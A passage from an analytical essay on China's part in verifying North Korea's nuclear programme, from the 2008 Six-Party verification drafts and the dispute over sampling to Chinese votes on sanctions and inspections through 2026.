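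The agreement of 3 October 2007, *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007), went further by committing North Korea to disable its reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel factory at Yongbyon by the end of the year. Disabling them meant putting enough equipment out of action that a restart would take at least a year. The methods had to be "acceptable to all Parties, scientific, safe, verifiable, and consistent with international standards". By the same date North Korea had to provide "a complete and correct declaration of all its nuclear programs". The parties did not write down how the declaration would be checked, which gave North Korea its best argument a year later.

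China played only a small part in the technical work. Chinese specialists joined American and Russian ones in surveying Yongbyon in September 2007, but under the October agreement the United States led the disablement and provided the initial funding, "at the request of the other Parties". American monitors and IAEA staff stayed at the site. China had engineers who could have shared the work, as it later showed at Arak, so its small role suggests that it saw itself more as the host of the talks than as an inspector.

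### What a plutonium declaration can hide

North Korea gave China its declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. It said it had produced about 37 kilograms of plutonium, according to Crail's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, whereas an American report to Congress had estimated up to 50. Insook Kim's *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy* cites reports of a declared stockpile of 30.8 kilograms. This number may be lower because a stockpile excludes plutonium used in the 2006 test or left in waste.

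North Korea's production figure was 13 kilograms of plutonium below the top American estimate. That difference would be enough for one bomb by the IAEA's standard of 8 kilograms, or two if a bomb needs only 6. The Americans might have been wrong. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, so no outsiders had watched the reactor for four and a half years.

To hide that much plutonium by falsifying its reactor records, North Korea would have to omit the equivalent of about two years of running at full power. As a rule of thumb, a graphite reactor like Yongbyon's makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. If it ran at 20 megawatts all year, it would make 20 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or about 6.6 kilograms. Lowering the recorded power a little every day would be less conspicuous than deleting whole periods of operation. North Korea could also report the reactor's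 output accurately and exaggerate how much plutonium the reprocessing plant had lost in its waste.

In May 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records. Analysts could check the pages against one another, but the North Korean government had written all of them.

Samples can be used to test the total without relying on the records. The graphite blocks around the fuel normally stay in place for the life of the reactor. Neutrons gradually change trace impurities in the graphite from one isotope to another, so a laboratory can use a small piece to estimate how many neutrons passed through it, and from that roughly how much plutonium the reactor ever made. Samples from the waste tanks help show how much plutonium the chemists left behind. If the graphite analysis gave an estimate of 50 kilograms and the logs added up to 37, something in the logs would be false.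 Crail reports that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought samples, together with documents and access to scientists, would give "a high degree of confidence" in the total.

Samples from Yongbyon could not have shown where the plutonium had gone or how many bombs North Korea had. They also could not have ruled out a uranium enrichment plant elsewhere, which Washington also suspected. To do that, inspectors would have needed to visit undeclared sites. Sampling and access to undeclared sites were therefore the two powers most likely to expose a false declaration, and North Korea resisted both.

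### Three measures out of five

The other parties knew what the United States wanted well before they agreed on any rules. On 4 June 2008 the American ambassador to the IAEA told its Board that inspectors should take samples and copy documents, according to Trend (2008), an Azerbaijani news agency. Two weeks later Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice listed her requirements: access to sites, removal of samples, forensic analysis, documents, and interviews with staff.

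On the day of North Korea's declaration, the head of China's delegation, Wu Dawei, announced that the declaration "will be subject to verification" and that the parties had agreed on guiding principles. His announcement, in the National Committee on North Korea's *Statement by the Chair* (2008), does not state the principles or give a date.

On 12 July, the parties issued a more specific communiqué in Beijing. It set up a verification mechanism, made up of experts from the six countries, that would report to the talks' working group on denuclearization ("The World and Japan" Database, 2008). The experts could visit facilities, read documents and interview technical staff, but could take "other measures" only if all six governments agreed to them (Crail, *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*, and The Korea Times, *China Issues Draft of Verification Protocol Over NK Nukes*).

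The parties had listed three of Rice's five requirements, leaving out sampling and forensic analysis. Either could still be added as an "other measure", but only if North Korea agreed, so North Korea could limit how intrusive the inspections would be.

It would be unfair to blame China alone for this. Wu chaired the meeting and China issued the communiqué, but the United States accepted it too, presumably expecting to fill in the rest later. The same is true of the minor part it left for the IAEA. The parties "can welcome" the agency to provide "consultancy and assistance" when necessary, which Crail thought would make its role marginal. On the legal-principle view, China should have wanted the competent international body in charge. Instead it presided over a scheme in which six governments would do the inspecting themselves. (In its defence, North Korea had announced its withdrawal from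 the treaty that normally gives the IAEA its authority.)

### From "upon request" to "mutual consent"

The United States presented its own draft in mid-July. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009) reproduces an undated American memo from that summer, which The Washington Post had published. The memo's sentences on the three named measures and on the IAEA match the communiqué almost word for word, so the Americans had either copied the July wording or supplied it. The rest of the memo goes much further than the communiqué.

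Experts would have "full access upon request to any site, facility or location", whether or not North Korea had declared it. They could copy original records and take the copies home, interview scientists and technicians anywhere, stay as long as they needed, and return. They could remove samples of nuclear material, equipment, waste and the surrounding environment. They would also take pieces of graphite from the reactor once North Korea had removed the fuel. The IAEA would advise the six countries' experts and apply its own safeguards, including sampling, to everything declared.

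These demands exceeded even those of an Additional Protocol. They also gave China an unusually large part in inspecting weapons work. To avoid spreading bomb designs, only experts from the NPT's nuclear-weapon states could inspect it, which among the six parties meant the United States, Russia and China. Chinese experts would have taken samples at North Korean weapons sites and questioned the people who worked there.

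North Korea called the access terms "coercive", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan*. It also objected to having to agree to a verification protocol before the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States had restated its commitment to begin that removal in the October 2007 agreement. President George W. Bush started the procedure in June 2008 and was legally free to finish it on 11 August, but Washington waited for a protocol. North Korea stopped disabling its plants on 14 August and later began to restore them.

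North Korea had a case under the text of the 2007 agreement, which did not make a verification protocol a condition of that phase. The United States replied that a declaration could not count as complete until the parties had agreed how to check it. That requirement is sensible for arms control, but it is hard to find in what the six governments had signed.

A revised draft of 22 August drew no substantive answer from North Korea. It did, however, invite an American team to Pyongyang for talks from 1 to 3 October. The results appear in U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), a one-page summary:

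- Experts from all six countries could take part.
- They would have access to all declared sites and, "based on mutual consent", to undeclared ones.
- They could use "scientific procedures, including sampling and forensic activities".
- The IAEA would have "an important consultative and support role".
- The rules would cover any uranium enrichment and any nuclear exports as well as plutonium.

North Korea had declared about 15 sites, but it was unclear whether these included its nuclear test site. In the U.S. Department of State's *Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks* (2008), Paula DeSutter, the department's head of verification, defended "mutual consent". She argued that inspectors always depend on the host for transport and escorts, and that a right on paper to go anywhere at any time gives "a false sense of security". She is right about the practicalities,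 but inspectors can report a refusal as a breach only if they have a right of access.

DeSutter was firmer about samples, telling reporters that North Korea had "agreed to the removal of samples" and that an American military laboratory would analyse them. However, only part of the deal was in writing, and officials would not say which terms were written and which were spoken. Asian diplomats told the Arms Control Association that Washington had shared little about the spoken terms. They doubted that North Korea would soon put in writing terms it had just insisted on leaving unwritten.

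On 13 November North Korea's foreign ministry confirmed the diplomats' doubts by denying that it had agreed to sampling. It would allow only "field visits, confirmation of documents, and interviews with technicians", and only after the promised energy aid had arrived. These were the three measures on the list China had issued as chair in July, which North Korea now treated as an upper limit. The State Department answered on 24 November that sampling "is part of the agreement", according to Space Daily's *US expects NKorea to formally agree to sampling in Beijing* (2008).

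Both statements could have been true if North Korea meant only the written part of the understandings and the Americans meant all of them. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, later described the problem as getting the understandings from Pyongyang "onto paper". China took on that task in December.

### The draft of 9 December

China has not published its drafts. The best account of them is the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*, which draws on a report in the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh and on diplomats who confirmed it. According to both, the drafts did not mention sampling and used phrases such as "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards", which China hoped would lead to consensus.

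China took both phrases from language that one side or the other had already used. The American summary of October gave sampling as an example of "scientific procedures", and China seems to have kept the general term and dropped the example. "International standards" came from the October 2007 agreement, which North Korea had accepted, and since the summer Washington had been demanding a protocol that met such standards.

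The wording would have let both sides keep their positions on sampling. The Americans could have argued that "international standards" included sampling, since it is normal in international inspections, as DeSutter had pointed out. North Korea could have replied that it had never agreed to it. The dispute would have resumed when inspectors first tried to take samples, but by then they would at least have been at Yongbyon.

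| | US draft, mid-2008 | US–North Korean understandings, October 2008 | China's draft, 9 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Any site on request, declared or not | Declared sites; others by mutual consent | Unknown |
| Sampling | Listed in detail; experts may take samples abroad | Included, by the US account; North Korea denied it | Not named; "scientific verification procedures" |
| IAEA | Advises the six and applies safeguards to declared material | "Important consultative and support role" | Unknown |
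| Timing | Prompt access and repeat visits | To start once the six adopt a protocol | Unknown |

The gaps in the last column limit any judgement of China's intentions. If the draft allowed visits to undeclared sites on request, it was much stronger than its omission of sampling suggests. The draft seems unlikely to have allowed such visits, because the United States had already given up on them in October and China was trying to combine existing positions.

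There may also have been a second document. On 9 December The Korea Times, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, described a compromise under consideration in which the main text would be deliberately vague and the parties would put an agreement on sampling in a separate, secret paper. The report doesn't identify who proposed this. The same day an anonymous source told Yonhap that sampling was "not a contentious issue any more", according to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 10 December, 2008* (2008). Perhaps the source believed that the secret paper had settled the issue, but within a day it was clear that sampling was still unresolved.

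### Four days in Beijing

Japan, South Korea and the United States had coordinated their position before the meeting opened on 8 December. They wanted to get North Korea's written consent to sampling and to tie energy aid to it.

China spent much of the first day consulting each delegation separately, then held a joint session of about an hour that evening. Hill (2008), in *Evening Walkthrough at the Six-Party Talks*, told reporters that China's task was "to try to amalgamate those positions into a single document". He expected the understandings from Pyongyang to be the key element. The North Koreans did not speak against sampling that evening and said only that they wanted to see China's paper. The South Korean envoy, Kim Sook, was more pessimistic and told reporters that North Korea was not ready to compromise.

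China handed out the draft on the second day and resumed its separate meetings. By the third morning, each of the allies had asked for changes. According to Capital FM's *China draft studied by nuclear envoys*, Japan's envoy, Akitaka Saiki, saw "many places" to improve, and Kim Sook wanted to replace "ambiguous expressions" with "clearly verifiable and transparent" ones. Hill was milder, saying that China had been merging different drafts, "including our own", and that Washington had sent mainly details and new wording.

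Later that day Hill said that "most delegations were prepared to work with the Chinese text" but that North Korea was not. The three governments that wanted sampling in writing were willing to start from a text that didn't name it, while North Korea rejected even the vague version. It had probably concluded, probably correctly, that the Americans would later interpret the vague wording to include sampling.

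The talks ran a day longer than planned and ended on 11 December without a protocol. Rice said that the parties had agreed on about 80 per cent of it and that North Korea would not accept the rest, which covered the scientific procedures that inspectors might use "to sample the soil". Her account may be too optimistic, because Bezlova (2008), in *North Korea*, reported that the parties had also left open who would inspect, when and where.

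The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chairman's Statement of the Six-Party Talks* (2008), China's closing text, does not directly acknowledge the failure. It says the parties "evaluated the progress made towards agreement on terms for verification" and would welcome "assistance and consultancy from the IAEA in the course of verification", which is slightly warmer than July's "when necessary". It does not mention sampling. The parties also agreed to complete the disablement and the energy aid in parallel, with no mention of verification as a condition, so the allies had failed to link aid to inspection.

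### Fuel for disablement

North Korea's reward for disabling Yongbyon was a million tons of heavy fuel oil or its equivalent, and the other parties had delivered about 60 per cent of it by the start of 2009. On 12 December 2008 the State Department announced that shipments would stop unless North Korea agreed on verification. The United States had just finished delivering its 200,000 tons, so it had no fuel left to withhold. Japan had never contributed, because of a dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. Any real pressure therefore had to come from China, Russia or South Korea.

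South Korea put its next delivery under review. Russia was "surprised" by the American announcement and continued its deliveries. On 16 December China's foreign ministry said that the parties had confirmed the 2007 agreements, "including on fuel oil deliveries", and China planned to provide the equivalent of about another 99,000 tons by the end of January.

China had the better reading of the agreement, in which the parties had promised fuel in return for disablement and had not mentioned a protocol. China could also point to the progress of the disablement, which North Korea had threatened to slow if the aid stopped. A North Korean source told the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the work would go on because Chinese and Russian aid was still coming. By January North Korea had completed eight of the 11 agreed steps and removed about 6,000 of the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods, which made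 it harder to produce more plutonium.

Still, eight of the 11 steps were already complete in July. North Korea had also halved the pace of unloading, from 30 rods a day to 15, while complaining that the fuel was late. It could slow the process China was paying for whenever it liked.

The unloading also affected sampling, because the American draft let experts take graphite only after the fuel was out. In October about 3,000 rods remained, which at 15 a day meant 200 more days. Even if North Korea had accepted every American demand in December, the graphite samples would have been months away. This partly supports North Korea's position that sampling belonged to a later phase, though inspectors could have sampled the waste much sooner, and a written promise would have required no action in the meantime.

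The fuel decision is better evidence for the enforcement-limits view than anything in China's draft. China had supported verification in every joint text since 2005, but when North Korea refused the measure that would have made it effective, China continued the benefits. But the American demand added a new condition to an existing agreement, so one refusal to impose it doesn't show that China would resist every penalty.

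### What China wanted from the text

The evidence favours, with some reservations, the view that China wanted wording on inspection loose enough that nobody would walk out of the talks. China may instead have wanted effective inspection and failed to get North Korea to agree.

China left out the one word in dispute after North Korea had publicly denied agreeing to sampling, when everyone could see how North Korea would use an ambiguity. China also seems to have stopped trying rather early. A diplomat in Beijing told Bezlova that the Chinese decided against pressing North Korea harder because they thought it was waiting for the new American administration and saw "not much point investing more effort at this stage". This is one anonymous account, but China's willingness to keep sending fuel supports it.

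Some Chinese specialists were less patient with North Korea than their government was. Zhang Liangui of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, told Reuters during the talks that North Korea was setting conditions because "it hasn't made the fundamental choice to abandon nuclear weapons". Other experts, at a forum in Shanghai that November, thought denuclearization would be hard to achieve and did not matter much to China, according to a Hankyoreh report in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 December, 2008* (2008). Neither view was official, but if the Shanghai experts reflected wider opinion, China had little reason to risk a quarrel with North Korea over soil samples.

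China's defenders can reasonably reply that the United States had also settled for a vague text in October. American negotiators wanted a deal, and when North Korea would not consent to sampling in writing, they accepted a spoken promise. A reporter told the State Department that outside experts and even some American officials called the result a cynical effort to keep the process on "life support" until the next president took over. If a vague text proved that China did not want inspection, the October deal would prove the same about the Bush administration, which nobody believes. Negotiators often accept vague wording because they can't get the other side to agree to anything more specific.

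It is also doubtful that North Korea would have agreed to sampling that week, whatever the wording. PBS (2008) quotes Koh Yu-hwan, a South Korean academic, who thought North Korea would never allow sampling in this phase because it was "a bargaining chip" to keep until the end. Gary Samore, a former White House official, expected North Korea to give way eventually "if the price is right". If they were right, naming sampling in China's draft would only have made the talks fail a day or two sooner.

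The draft also seems to count against a simple version of the alignment view, which would predict that China would try to protect North Korea. To do that, China could have proposed only July's three measures, which North Korea had just said it would accept. But China added the "scientific verification procedures" that North Korea then refused. It asked for more than North Korea wanted to give, though for less than the Americans, Japanese and South Koreans thought they needed.

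China probably wanted inspectors in North Korea and would have been content to learn later what they could do there. It cared more about having an agreement than about whether inspectors could use it to expose a false declaration. The main reason to doubt this is the reported secret paper. If China wrote it, and it required North Korea to hand over samples, then the vague public text was meant to save North Korea's face, and China was seeking much more effective inspection than its draft suggests.

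## China's votes and enforcement on North Korea, 1993 to 2026

The verification rules that China drafted in 2008 had to be acceptable to North Korea. Votes in the IAEA's Board and the Security Council do not need North Korea's consent, so they show more directly what China does when North Korea refuses inspectors. China opposed reporting North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 but supported doing so in 2003. In 2006 it voted to order North Korea to give inspectors more access than any safeguards agreement requires. In 2022 it vetoed new sanctions, and since 2025 its accounts of summits with Kim Jong Un have not mentioned denuclearization.

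The table gives tallies in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Proposal | Tally | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | Board: report North Korea for refusing special inspections | 2 against, 4 abstaining | Against |
| 11 May 1993 | Resolution 825: call on North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement | 13–0–2 | Abstained |
| 12 February 2003 | Board: report North Korea again | 31–0–2 | For |
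| 15 July 2006 | Resolution 1695: condemn missile launches | 15–0–0 | For |
| 14 October 2006 | Resolution 1718: first full sanctions, wider IAEA access | 15–0–0 | For |
| June 2009 to December 2017 | Nine further resolutions imposing or extending sanctions | 15–0–0 each | For |
| 26 May 2022 | US draft: tighten sanctions | 13–2–0 | Against (veto) |
| 28 March 2024 | Draft: extend the experts' panel | 13–1–1 | Abstained |

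### From opposing a referral to supporting one

In early 1993 North Korea was in much the same position as Iran in 2020. It had a safeguards agreement in force, inspectors wanted to see two sites it had not declared, and nobody had bombed its nuclear facilities. North Korea had told the IAEA that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples pointed to several separations. The agency therefore asked for special inspections of the two sites, which it suspected held nuclear waste, according to the Arms Control Association's *Comments and Background on IAEA Action on North Korea* (1993). The waste would have helped show whose account was right.

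North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It had given no positive response by the end of March, according to the Board's resolution of 1 April, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993). The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Whitaker (1993) reported in *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* that China and Libya voted against, while Pakistan, India, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

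This vote is hard to reconcile with the legal-principle view, because the inspection request came from the body with the authority to make it and rested on an agreement that North Korea had concluded only a year before. But the resolution also contained the referral, and China may have been objecting to that rather than to the inspection. China's June 2020 vote against a resolution on Iran is harder to explain on this view, because that resolution carried no referral.

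Six weeks later, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement and reconsider leaving the NPT. Thirteen members voted in favour and none against, with China and Pakistan abstaining (United Nations, 1993). China had voted no in the Board, where it could not change the result, but it did not use its veto in the Council. It seems to have wanted to show Pyongyang that it disapproved of the pressure without blocking it.

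The Council's text did not mention sanctions. In May of that year, The Independent reported that China opposed them and feared that they would set a precedent. South Korea opposed them too, though it welcomed the vote as a sign that the North could no longer rely on China.

China had apparently changed sides by the next referral. In December 2002 North Korea cut the agency's seals, obstructed its cameras and ordered its inspectors out, then declared that it had left the NPT as of 11 January 2003. The Board reported it again on 12 February by 31 votes to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). That record does not name the governments that voted in favour, and two of the Board's 35 members are missing from the count. China's yes vote is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the absence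 of North Korea's closest partner would have been newsworthy.

The grounds for this referral closely resemble those that China later rejected for Iran. The Board insisted that the safeguards agreement still bound North Korea and said it was "essential and urgent" that North Korea let the agency do its work. It reported North Korea partly because inspectors could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. In November 2022, China voted against a resolution that used the phrase "essential and urgent" about Iran, and in September 2026 it voted against referring Iran on much the same ground of failure to verify.

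Russia also argued for delay in 2003, but China was apparently not persuaded. Russia called the referral "premature and counterproductive", said that it would harm dialogue, and would have supported it if Washington had opened direct talks with Pyongyang. Li Song made a similar argument to the Board in 2026, when he said that a referral of Iran would close a door that negotiations had just opened.

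China's veto does not explain why it supported a referral to the Security Council in 2003 but opposed one in September 2026. In 2003 China knew it could block anything the Council did next, and the Council did very little until North Korea's missile launches of July 2006. But China had the same veto in 2026, so if the veto made the first referral harmless, it made the second largely harmless too.

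The 2003 vote also shows that China does not simply vote with Russia. The two have voted together every time on Iran, but they split on North Korea in both 1993 votes, when Russia took the tougher position, and again in 2003, when China did.

### The access demand of 2006

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. Paragraph 6 of the resolution sets out what North Korea must open to inspectors. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) prints the full resolution and the speeches.

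The paragraph orders North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and existing programmes "in a complete, verifiable and irreversible manner". North Korea must also comply strictly with the NPT's rules and its own safeguards agreement, although it said it had left the treaty. In addition, it must give the IAEA "transparency measures extending beyond these requirements", including whatever access to people, documents, equipment and facilities the agency considers necessary.

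For the suspicious workshop described at the start, this would remove most of the protections the state keeps even under an Additional Protocol. Under Resolution 1718, the agency could ask for access to the workshop, its purchase records and its technicians together. The paragraph gives North Korea no right to cover equipment or propose a substitute. It doesn't mention sampling, but an agency that decides for itself what access it needs could presumably ask for that too.

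The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. North Korea's ambassador was in the room and "totally rejected" the resolution. China voted for the paragraph anyway, so it evidently did not believe that inspectors need the host's consent to each demand. It had already voted for wider orders on Iraq. Resolutions 707 of 1991 and 1441 of 2002, both unanimous, demanded unconditional and unrestricted access to any site, record or person. China voted for a similar order on Iran in 2010, though that one concerned only the agency's outstanding questions.

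China may not have expected anyone to use the power. The paragraph sets no deadline and no procedure for disputes, and the agency then had no inspectors in North Korea. China went on to draft the Six-Party agreement of February 2007, which gave North Korea back a say in decisions that the Council had left to the agency four months earlier. China retreated further in December 2008, when its verification draft left out the word "sampling".

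The United States also accepted the February 2007 terms. Even so, the contrast suggests that China will vote for very wide inspection access but will not insist on it once North Korea is negotiating.

### Cargo and the consent of the flag state

China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, voted for Resolution 1718 but said in explaining his vote that China disapproved of searching North Korea's incoming and outgoing cargo and had reservations about what the resolution said on the subject. He urged other countries to avoid provocative steps that could raise tension.

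China accepted a sweeping order to open nuclear sites but balked at the cargo provision, which was much weaker. That provision only "called upon" states to inspect cargo as necessary, under their own laws and in line with international law.

The most likely reason is that cargo searches don't require North Korea's help. Inspectors can't enter a laboratory if Pyongyang refuses, but any port or navy can stop a ship. Searches also affect China directly, because most of North Korea's trade crosses the Chinese border or goes through Chinese ports. By 2025 China accounted for 98 per cent of North Korea's official trade, according to the Hindustan Times' *Economic cooperation, nuclear weapons and shift from Russia*.

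The American ambassador, John Bolton, had given China another reason. He told the Council that the new inspections would build on the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments that China had declined to join. (China also had a grievance of its own from 1993, when American accusations led to a search of a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe.)

China's objection did not last in its original form. Over the next eleven years it voted for each step that made the rules stricter.

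| Resolution | Cargo and ships in a state's territory or ports | Ships on the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | States asked to inspect cargo as necessary | No separate rule |
| 1874, June 2009 | States asked to inspect suspicious cargo | Search with the flag state's consent; if it refuses, it must send the ship to a port |
| 2094, March 2013 | States must inspect suspicious cargo and turn away ships that refused a search | Consent still needed |
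| 2270, March 2016 | States must inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea | Consent still needed |
| 2375, September 2017 | No major change | Consent still needed; a ship whose flag state neither consents nor diverts it risks blacklisting |
| 2397, December 2017 | States must seize and inspect suspicious ships in port, and may do so in their own waters | Consent still needed |

By the end of 2017 states had firm duties in their ports, but on the high seas they still needed the flag state's consent to board a ship. If a Japanese patrol ship suspects that a freighter flying a third country's flag is carrying North Korean coal, Japan must ask that country's government for permission to board. If the government refuses, it must order the freighter to a convenient port for inspection. If it neither consents nor does this, the Council's sanctions committee can consider blacklisting the freighter,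 which would oblige the flag state to strike the ship off its register.

All 15 Council members sit on that committee, and it decides by consensus, so China could block the blacklisting. If the freighter flies North Korea's flag, the patrol needs Pyongyang's permission.

The first US draft of Resolution 2375 would have let states use "all necessary measures", the Security Council's usual wording for force, to stop and search blacklisted ships on the high seas. The sponsors dropped the phrase after bargaining with China and Russia. China's limit was therefore fairly consistent. It would let the Council tell each state what to do inside its own jurisdiction, but would not let one state's navy board another's ships without permission. Requiring permission is ordinary maritime law, and many governments with no sympathy for North Korea would defend it.

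The port rules count somewhat against the self-exemption view, because they bound China more than any other state. China accepted a legal duty to inspect every North Korean consignment on its territory, but its own officers were to carry out the inspections, and no foreigner had a right to watch. The nearest thing to outside scrutiny was a panel of experts that the Council created in 2009 to report on how states applied the sanctions. The panel's reports repeatedly described North Korean coal reaching waters off Chinese ports.

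### The veto of 2022 and the end of the experts' panel

In December 2017 China voted for Resolution 2397, which committed the Council to restrict North Korea's oil supplies further if it tested another nuclear device or launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea launched such missiles again in 2022, and on 26 May the United States put forward a draft that would, among other things, have cut the oil it could legally import. China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first time the two had vetoed further sanctions on North Korea (Gan, Seo and Xiong, 2025, *Xi and Kim pledge deeper ties*).

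China argued that more sanctions would only deepen the confrontation and that Washington should offer relief to restart talks. It had made a similar argument since December 2019, when it and Russia circulated a draft to lift some of the existing sanctions. That proposal had a reasonable basis at the time, because North Korea had not tested a nuclear device or an intercontinental missile for two years and had received no sanctions relief in return. The pause in testing had ended by May 2022, but China had not changed its position.

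Two of the resolutions that China supported in 2017 responded to intercontinental missile launches, including the one that contained the promise about oil, so China cannot say that it reserves sanctions for nuclear tests. The 2022 veto is one of the clearest cases in which China blocked action that a resolution it had voted for said the Council would take. The promise set no amount or date, but a veto of any cut at all is hard to reconcile with even a loose reading of it.

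On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts' panel, and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended a month later. Russia had a motive that China lacked, because it was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine and the panel had begun to investigate that trade. Abstaining did not hurt China's standing with either side, since a Chinese vote in favour could not have saved the panel and Russia had already taken responsibility for ending it.

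In September 2026, by contrast, China vetoed the renewal of the equivalent panel for Iran. Much of the difference comes from China's legal argument that the sanctions on Iran have expired, which it has never said of those on North Korea. China could not lift the North Korean sanctions alone, because a new resolution needs nine votes and the United States could veto it, but it does control how strictly it applies them.

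China seems to uphold the UN sanctions on North Korea in principle but apply them selectively, judging by remarks from Park Jong-chol, a professor at Gyeongsang National University. He told a seminar in Seoul in December 2025 that China, unlike Russia, still upheld both denuclearization and the sanctions, KBS World (2025) reported. He thought this was the main reason high-level exchanges with Pyongyang had not resumed that year. He also said that China was letting North Korean workers stay in its border regions on humanitarian grounds, and that vehicles and heavy equipment were still going into North Korea. Resolution 2397 bans exports of such goods to North Korea and required states to send the workers home by the end of 2019.

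### Silence on denuclearization

China used to routinely name denuclearization as its goal. The word appeared in statements after all five meetings between Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019, according to The Korea Herald's *Kim returns with symbolic recognition* (2025). It was missing from China's account of their next meeting, in Beijing in September 2025. ABC Color (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper, pointed out that the Chinese government's white paper on arms control that November did not list denuclearization as an aim for the peninsula. The document referred to peace, stability and a political solution.

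In May 2026, the White House claimed that Xi and Donald Trump shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. When reporters asked about the claim, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied it. He said China's policy had "continuity and consistency" and that China was working for a political settlement "in our own way" (Anadolu, 2026). Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the American claim false.

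Xi went to Pyongyang in June. Neither the official accounts of the talks nor the article he published in North Korea's main newspaper mentioned denuclearization. Kim came to Beijing in December, on the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years. This time there was no mention of the "Korean Peninsula" either, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China*. Xi promised to safeguard the two countries' common interests.

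Between those visits, on 19 November, Xi met Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, which appears in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". It does not name North Korea or mention inspection, although the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed the Korean peninsula. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) calls the nuclear language "modest and non-committal", which seems right.

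The declaration also calls "the principle of state consent" paramount, in a sentence objecting to the International Criminal Court. Although the wording resembles China's position on inspection, the United States signed the declaration too.

One interpretation is that China has accepted North Korea's arsenal. Wu Qiang, an independent political analyst in Beijing, told CNN after the 2025 summit that China was "effectively acquiescing to North Korea's nuclear status". Tong Zhao, who had already seen a major policy change, said after the December 2026 summit that Kim had visited important nuclear facilities before both of that year's meetings. Zhao interpreted the visits as a signal to Beijing that the weapons were not open to negotiation, according to UA.News' *China's reports on Xi-Kim summit omit denuclearization*, a summary of a Korea Herald report. China then met Kim without publicly raising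 the weapons.

Zheng Jiyong of Tianjin Foreign Studies University offers a milder interpretation in an analysis for the Brookings Institution, quoted by ABC Color. He says that Beijing increasingly wants to stabilise the peninsula first and denuclearise it later. In his account, Beijing considers a rigid disarmament strategy impractical and fears regional escalation more than a frozen nuclear standoff, because pressure on Pyongyang could push the United States, Japan and South Korea into closer military cooperation. Zheng insists that China is not recognising North Korea as a legitimate nuclear state and does not want other governments to treat the North's nuclear status as normal.

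China's formal statements support Zheng's view. On 26 November its ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, said that the "authority, continuity and integrity" of the NPT must be upheld and that China's position was unchanged. The embassy referred reporters back to those remarks after the December summit, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea* (2026). The treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, so upholding it rules out formally recognizing North Korea as a sixth.

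A senior official in South Korea's presidential office made the same point in The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), saying that China "has never used expressions recognizing North Korea as a nuclear weapons state". His government needs Beijing's help and has reason to interpret Beijing's silence favorably, but he also said that the omission could send Pyongyang the wrong message and that Seoul kept raising it.

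The two readings differ less than they seem to, because China could refuse to recognise North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state while making no practical demands of it. China already treats Pakistan this way. It has tolerated Pakistan's nuclear weapons for decades but has never recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and it still calls on every state outside the treaty to join without nuclear weapons.

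Zheng's account would be more convincing if China were asking for inspectors in North Korea, where the IAEA has had none since April 2009. A freeze needs checking as much as disarmament does, because someone has to confirm that the reactor and the enrichment plants have stopped. If China wanted to stabilise first, it could propose seals and cameras, as the parties agreed for Yongbyon in 2007, without demanding that Kim give up any warheads. None of the Chinese statements around the 2026 summits proposed such monitoring.

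### When China changed course on each country

China last voted for a resolution pressing Iran in the Board in September 2012, and it first voted against one in June 2020. The gap is shorter for North Korea. China voted for new sanctions in December 2017, had proposed lifting some by December 2019, and vetoed a resolution in May 2022. If a single cause explains both changes, it most likely took effect between the end of 2017 and the middle of 2020.

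China explains its change on Iran by saying that the United States broke the nuclear deal in May 2018. The American withdrawal cannot explain China's change on North Korea, which had no part in that deal. Worsening relations between Beijing and Washington could explain both changes, as tariffs and the wider rivalry grew in the same months. Better relations with Iran and North Korea could also explain them. Kim had led North Korea for more than six years before he first met Xi, in March 2018, and China supported the harshest sanctions during that estrangement.

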